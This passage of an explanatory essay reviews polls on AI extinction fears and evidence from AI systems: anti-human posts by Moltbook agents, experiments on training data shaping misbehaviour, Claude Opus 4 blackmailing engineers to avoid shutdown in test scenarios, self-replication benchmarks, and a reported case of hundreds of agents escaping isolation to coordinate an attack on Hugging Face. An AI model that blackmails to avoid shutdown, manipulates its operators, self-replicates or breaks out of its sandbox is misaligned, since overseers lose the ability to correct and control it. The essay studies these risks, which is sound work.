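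Comparisons between different pollsters are less reliable. In 2023, 49 per cent of Anthis and colleagues' sample thought AI development was too fast, and in 2026 the Associated Press and NORC found 64 per cent. But 19 per cent of the earlier sample answered "not sure", while almost everyone in the later poll gave one of the three listed opinions. Excluding the unsure raises the 2023 figure to 60 per cent, which removes most of the increase.

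Support for a pause seems to have fallen, though the two polls asked about different pauses. In April 2023 YouGov found that 57 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development when the question gave no arguments for or against it. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. The Politico question set no time limit, which makes the pause a bigger step than six months, so people could have become more cautious and still given these answers.

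### The same risk in different words

The two September polls covered much the same risk, with quite different results. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were concerned, but only 37 per cent of Politico's sample thought the risk significant or worse. Both figures can be right, because people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen. Quinnipiac also asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a weaker claim than that it will destroy humanity.

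Reporters can widen the gap when they summarise the answers. Politico combined its three highest answers and wrote that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams described the same people as fearful in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, although more than a third of them had said only that the risk was moderate. Seventeen per cent of respondents expected AI to destroy humanity.

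The answers a poll offers affect its results on policy in the same way. Nearly half of Politico's sample preferred a pause to carrying on. When Quinnipiac offered a milder option, 47 per cent chose to slow down and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Campaigners for and against a pause could therefore both cite polls accurately, since nearly half the country wants a pause in one and most people don't want to stop in another.

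Survey results about fear of AI can depend heavily on the statements used and the people sampled. In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 Americans whether they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) presented the finding as news in March 2026, when the answers were almost three years old. Yet in summer 2023, 48 per cent of Anthis and colleagues' much larger sample agreed with a more extreme claim, that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". Guingrich and Graziano recruited people from an online research site, and half of them had just spent at least ten minutes chatting with a chatbot. Either might have made the sample less worried than the general public.

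Agreement with a statement doesn't always reflect a settled view. In the same survey by Anthis and colleagues, 57 per cent agreed that humanity would be able to control powerful AI, while 48 per cent thought extinction likely. These figures add up to 105 per cent, so at least 5 per cent of respondents agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible if people use an AI they control to destroy themselves, but some respondents were probably just inclined to agree, whatever the statement.

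A YouGov poll in April 2023 showed a similar inconsistency. Forty-three per cent were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending from any cause, but 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending it. Anyone concerned about AI ending humanity should also be concerned about it ending from any cause. Naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine, as the flood does in the story of the water board. For comparison, two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and a quarter about an alien invasion.

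Changes of wording don't always matter. YouGov first asked about AI and extinction straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics objected, it dropped that introduction and listed AI alongside eight other threats, and again 46 per cent were concerned. It also tested three versions of its question about a pause. Support was 57 per cent with no arguments, 61 per cent with the case for a pause and 60 per cent with both sides, but each version went to only about 330 people, so these differences could be chance. When Anthis and colleagues put the question from the critics' point of view, support for a pause fell only from 69 to 66 per cent.

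These tests suggest that people's answers depend more on what they are asked to judge than on a sentence or two of argument. Asking for a number makes an especially large difference. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 18 per cent called the end of the human race at least somewhat likely within ten years. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' research put the chance at 5 per cent for the whole century. Some people who choose "somewhat likely" may mean little more than that they can imagine it happening.

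### What AI researchers say

AI researchers know more about the technology than the public does, and their estimates carry more weight. The most widely quoted estimates come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

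Wording affected the estimates too. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and its median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and its median was 10 per cent. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Like the 2022 survey, this one combined extinction with disempowerment.

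The researchers' dates varied even more. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two milestones are very similar, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Expertise in building AI evidently doesn't ensure consistent forecasts of its effects. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

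AI Impacts asked researchers what would happen, not what they would accept. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the classification of ways in which AI might kill everyone, has informally estimated that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction for one reason and about 10 per cent for another. The total would be between 10 and 15 per cent, depending on how much the two groups overlap. These figures are one researcher's impressions. Critch did not draw a random sample or ask everyone the same question, so the figures have no margin of error, and the people he knows may be unusual.

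A survey could test Kulveit's prediction that successionism is more common among AI developers than among equally well-informed outsiders. Researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions and promise anonymity, since few employees would want their company to know that they accepted human extinction. They would also need separate questions about humans dying out peacefully, machines killing them, and humans surviving under machine rule, because someone might accept one and be appalled by the others.

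## Observation of AI systems: what they say about replacing humans, and what they do

Present AI systems are the closest thing to a successor that anyone can examine. They write about replacing humans, and some can do parts of what a successor would have to do. These two kinds of evidence need separate treatment because a language model can write a manifesto for human extinction on request without being able to carry it out, and a system could, like Butler's machines, gain power without expressing hostility.

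### How agents describe humans

The largest collection of AI writing about replacing humans comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only. People set up the agents but are supposed to watch without posting. Most of the agents run on the program OpenClaw. Within days, agents had founded a lobster-themed religion and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

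Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, examined an archive of 1,084,831 posts and 1,111,020 comments by 103,408 agents. They searched the posts for sentence patterns that often carry generalisations, such as "humans are" followed by a trait, and found 17,343 candidate sentences. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, classified 10,943 of them as general claims about humans. Three students checked a sample of 280. The model's answers matched the students' majority view in 90 per cent of cases on whether a sentence made a general claim about humans, and in about 76 per cent on which trait the claim concerned.

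Just over half of the claims simply described people, for example as craving attention or missing their friends, and most of these were neutral. The other 5,248 assessed people on one of four traits. The last three columns of the table break down the claims about each trait.

| Trait | Share of the 5,248 claims | Critical, within the trait | Favourable, within the trait | Neutral, within the trait |
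|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Autonomy | 13.2% | 62% | 11% | 27% |
| Morality | 9.2% | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 49% | 32% | 19% |

Nearly three-quarters of these assessments were critical, but this is less alarming than it sounds. Psychologists would agree with one of the critical sentences, "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory" (memory for where they learned something). The roughly 3,800 critical sentences appeared in at most 0.35 per cent of the posts, although a search for fixed patterns will have missed claims phrased in other ways.

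Xu and colleagues looked for openly hostile posts separately. They searched for mentions of hostility to humans, read the results and sorted them into four families:

- Humans are operators whom agents can manipulate.
- Human oversight is slow, inattentive and mostly for show.
- Humans are obsolete and should give up intellectual authority to machines.
- Humans are illegitimate rulers whom agents should enslave, purge or replace.

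The last family includes the extinction rhetoric. Xu and colleagues call the hostile posts a small set but give no count for any family, so the study can't show how common such rhetoric is. The tone also varies widely. In one post, an agent recommends running a computer's fan at full speed whenever its owner walks in, so that it seems to be working hard.

They also checked whether hostile language spread. Of 36 posts that used labels such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had comments that repeated the label or a variant. Language models often pick up words from the text they are answering, so a fair test would compare this rate with how often agents repeat other unusual words.

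Two studies of the site's first weeks give better estimates of frequency. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used a keyword search to class 646 of 137,485 posts (0.47 per cent) as anti-human and 13,644 (9.92 per cent) as pro-human. It describes the anti-human posts as often satirical. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) used emotion-detection software on about 232,000 posts and found anger to be the main emotion in only 63. But a keyword search can't distinguish a threat from a joke, and emotion-detection software would miss a calm argument for replacing humanity.

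### Who wrote the posts?

Human prompting could explain much of the hostile material. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's supposed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found a flaw that let people post directly as any agent. Even without the flaw, owners can write a file that sets an agent's personality and tell the agent what to post.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post steadily. Li measured irregularity as:

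CoV = σ/μ

Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and counted agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent counted as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, while the rest fell in between. The earliest anti-human post came from an agent in the middle range.

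A security breach then closed the site for 44 hours, and agents had to log in again afterwards. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 per cent of all posts before the closure to 0.06 per cent after it, which suggests that these posts had depended on people who didn't return or had lost interest. High scores are not evidence that agents supported such posts. Three of the four highest-scoring posts that Zhang and colleagues list urged agents to free themselves, and Li attributes the accounts behind all three to a single human operator.

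The irregular timing Li relies on shows that something disturbed an agent's schedule, but not that a person wrote its words. An agent that posts on a regular schedule could also be following a hostile script from its owner. Li's account of the reopening is inconsistent too, with human-run agents returning first in one passage and automatic ones in another. Xu and colleagues, whose archive runs two months longer, didn't test for human prompting. The posts show that models can produce extinction rhetoric fluently, but nobody has traced any of it to an agent that was pursuing human extinction without human encouragement.

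### Do models repeat the stories they learn from?

A model might also produce hostile text, or act on it, because of its training data. That data includes novels, film plots and safety research about dangerous AI, so a model told that it is an AI assistant may behave like the AIs described there.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out text about AI, including science fiction about evil machines, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, which described AIs misbehaving for the one model and AIs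 resisting similar temptations for the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a good and a bad option. In one, inspired by *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Only some of the scenarios resembled situations in the invented documents.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
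|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. Extra bad examples had little effect, and none in situations they hadn't covered. A model choosing at random would make the bad choice half the time, so a score of 51 per cent doesn't indicate a preference for it. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter took out novels, news and safety research together, so the experiment can't separate the influence of fictional AIs such as Skynet from that of researchers who warn about such systems.

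Before releasing their models, companies train them further to make them helpful and safe. After this kind of training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model given extra examples of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained on more text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, although some models given the same material only late in training ended up worse.

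These results all come from small models choosing between two written options, and the researchers did not repeat their training runs because of the cost. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes preliminary experiments on whether the method also works for leading models that carry out tasks.

Anthropic tested a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4, in scenarios with fictional companies, where it blackmailed engineers in up to 96 per cent of runs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes this largely to what the model learned from its initial training text and to the failure of later safety training to correct it. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

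In Anthropic's published experiment, training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that the training reduced blackmail, but not what caused the blackmail. Because Anthropic combined the stories with the documents, the stories' share of the improvement is also unknown. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test, but says that its audits can't yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

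Stories can affect a model's behaviour even when their characters are not machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was trained further on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and begins to give subtly harmful advice, a turn that recalls Frankenstein's creature. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of test conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with rude users.

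In related experiments, models copied helpful characters more readily than dismissive ones, apparently because helpful characters resemble the assistant a model is trained to play. If that holds for ordinary training, stories about a friendly robot that turns on its owners may be a worse influence on models than stories about Skynet. But the experiments used a few thousand stories written to instil one habit, which is very different from the millions of unrelated documents models are normally trained on.

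Moltbook's posts may end up in training data. Brach and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on them, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37 to 19 per cent. Training on the same quantity of posts from Reddit, written mainly by people, lowered the score to 21 per cent. The drop seems to come mostly from training on forum posts, regardless of who wrote them.

### AI doing AI research

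Hostile text matters much less if AIs can't act on it. To take over by its own efforts, a successor would need to improve and reproduce without human help, act together with others of its kind, and keep what it gained. The argument from selection depends on reproduction, and Good's intelligence explosion on self-improvement.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The same month, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If Claude's share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028, close to OpenAI's target of March 2028 for a fully automated researcher.

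One reason for caution is that both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Another is that people still supervise the work and set its direction. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed human intervention. In an outside test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both results.

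Progress has not clearly accelerated either. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI capability, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is slightly faster but far from double the pace. The index may lag, since much of the work on a model released in September took place before Claude's share had grown. A sustained doubling of the pace over the next year or two would support Good's fourth premise.

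### Skills for self-replication

In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computers, obtaining a model's files and keeping copies running. The best system tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 when the institute counted only the hardest versions. The model struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

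Those results are old for this field, and later models are much more capable. Anthropic has since announced experiments suggesting that small models may be "only months away" from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens.

An AI that can do each part of a job may still fail at the whole. If an AI needed five steps to copy itself and each worked 80 per cent of the time, only about a third of attempts would succeed. But if it could keep trying, it would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Even then, a single copy on a smart oven would pose little threat, because it would have very little computing power and the owner could unplug it.

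### Seven hundred agents acting together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

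On an alarming reading of the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of AIs organised themselves against a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Much of the earlier coordination on Moltbook looks like the work of the agents' owners, an explanation that doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 13.7 per cent of Moltbook agents, such as shared naming patterns and duplicate posts, which fit groups of accounts run by the same person.

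The deflationary reading starts from METR's conclusion that the agents acted mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. They were all taking part in an evaluation run by one company, so their cooperation may reflect a shared task more than loyalty to their own kind. They ran on infrastructure OpenAI provided, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it had identified them. This explanation involves no wish to replace anybody, and it fits instrumental convergence because the harmful steps served an ordinary goal. The agents did real damage at Hugging Face for a reason unrelated to hostility, whereas the hostile talk on Moltbook had hardly any power behind it.

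### What would count as a lasting population

None of these systems has been shown to survive without people. On Moltbook, Li classed 629 agents as autonomous in the early days, and 474 of them did not post again during the two-week study. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that no lasting leaders or shared points of reference formed on the site. Claude does its research on computers that Anthropic controls, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not acquired an independent source of income or computing power.

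Epidemiologists ask how many people each patient infects, and the same measure suits self-copying AIs. Let R be the average number of working copies that each AI sets up before somebody deletes it. A population that starts at N₀ will then have this size after n generations:

N = N₀Rⁿ

A population of AIs that copy themselves grows only if R, the average number of copies each AI leaves, stays above one. If R is 0.9, 1,000 AIs shrink to about 350 after ten generations and about five after fifty. If R is 1.1, they grow to about 2,600 after ten generations and 117,000 after fifty. Tests such as RepliBench can help show whether R could be above zero. Whether it stays above one depends as much on how quickly people find and delete copies as on the AIs' skill.

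The telling observation would be a group of AIs that met three conditions for months. The group would pay for its own computing with money or resources that no person controlled, which would rule out a hidden owner. It would replace copies that people deleted. It would also survive a determined attempt by its developer and the authorities to shut it down, which would show that people were not merely tolerating it. Such a group might be hard to spot at first, so a lack of reports is only moderately reassuring.

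Even a group of AIs that met all three conditions might not be a successor. Rats find their own food, replace their losses and survive campaigns to exterminate them, but they don't rule the cities they live in. To dominate humans, the AIs would also need to control things people can't do without. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an independent population, because the AIs could belong to companies and obey them. Researchers would look for evidence of it in courts, ministries and boardrooms, where they could track how often people still overrule a machine's decision and what happens when they try.
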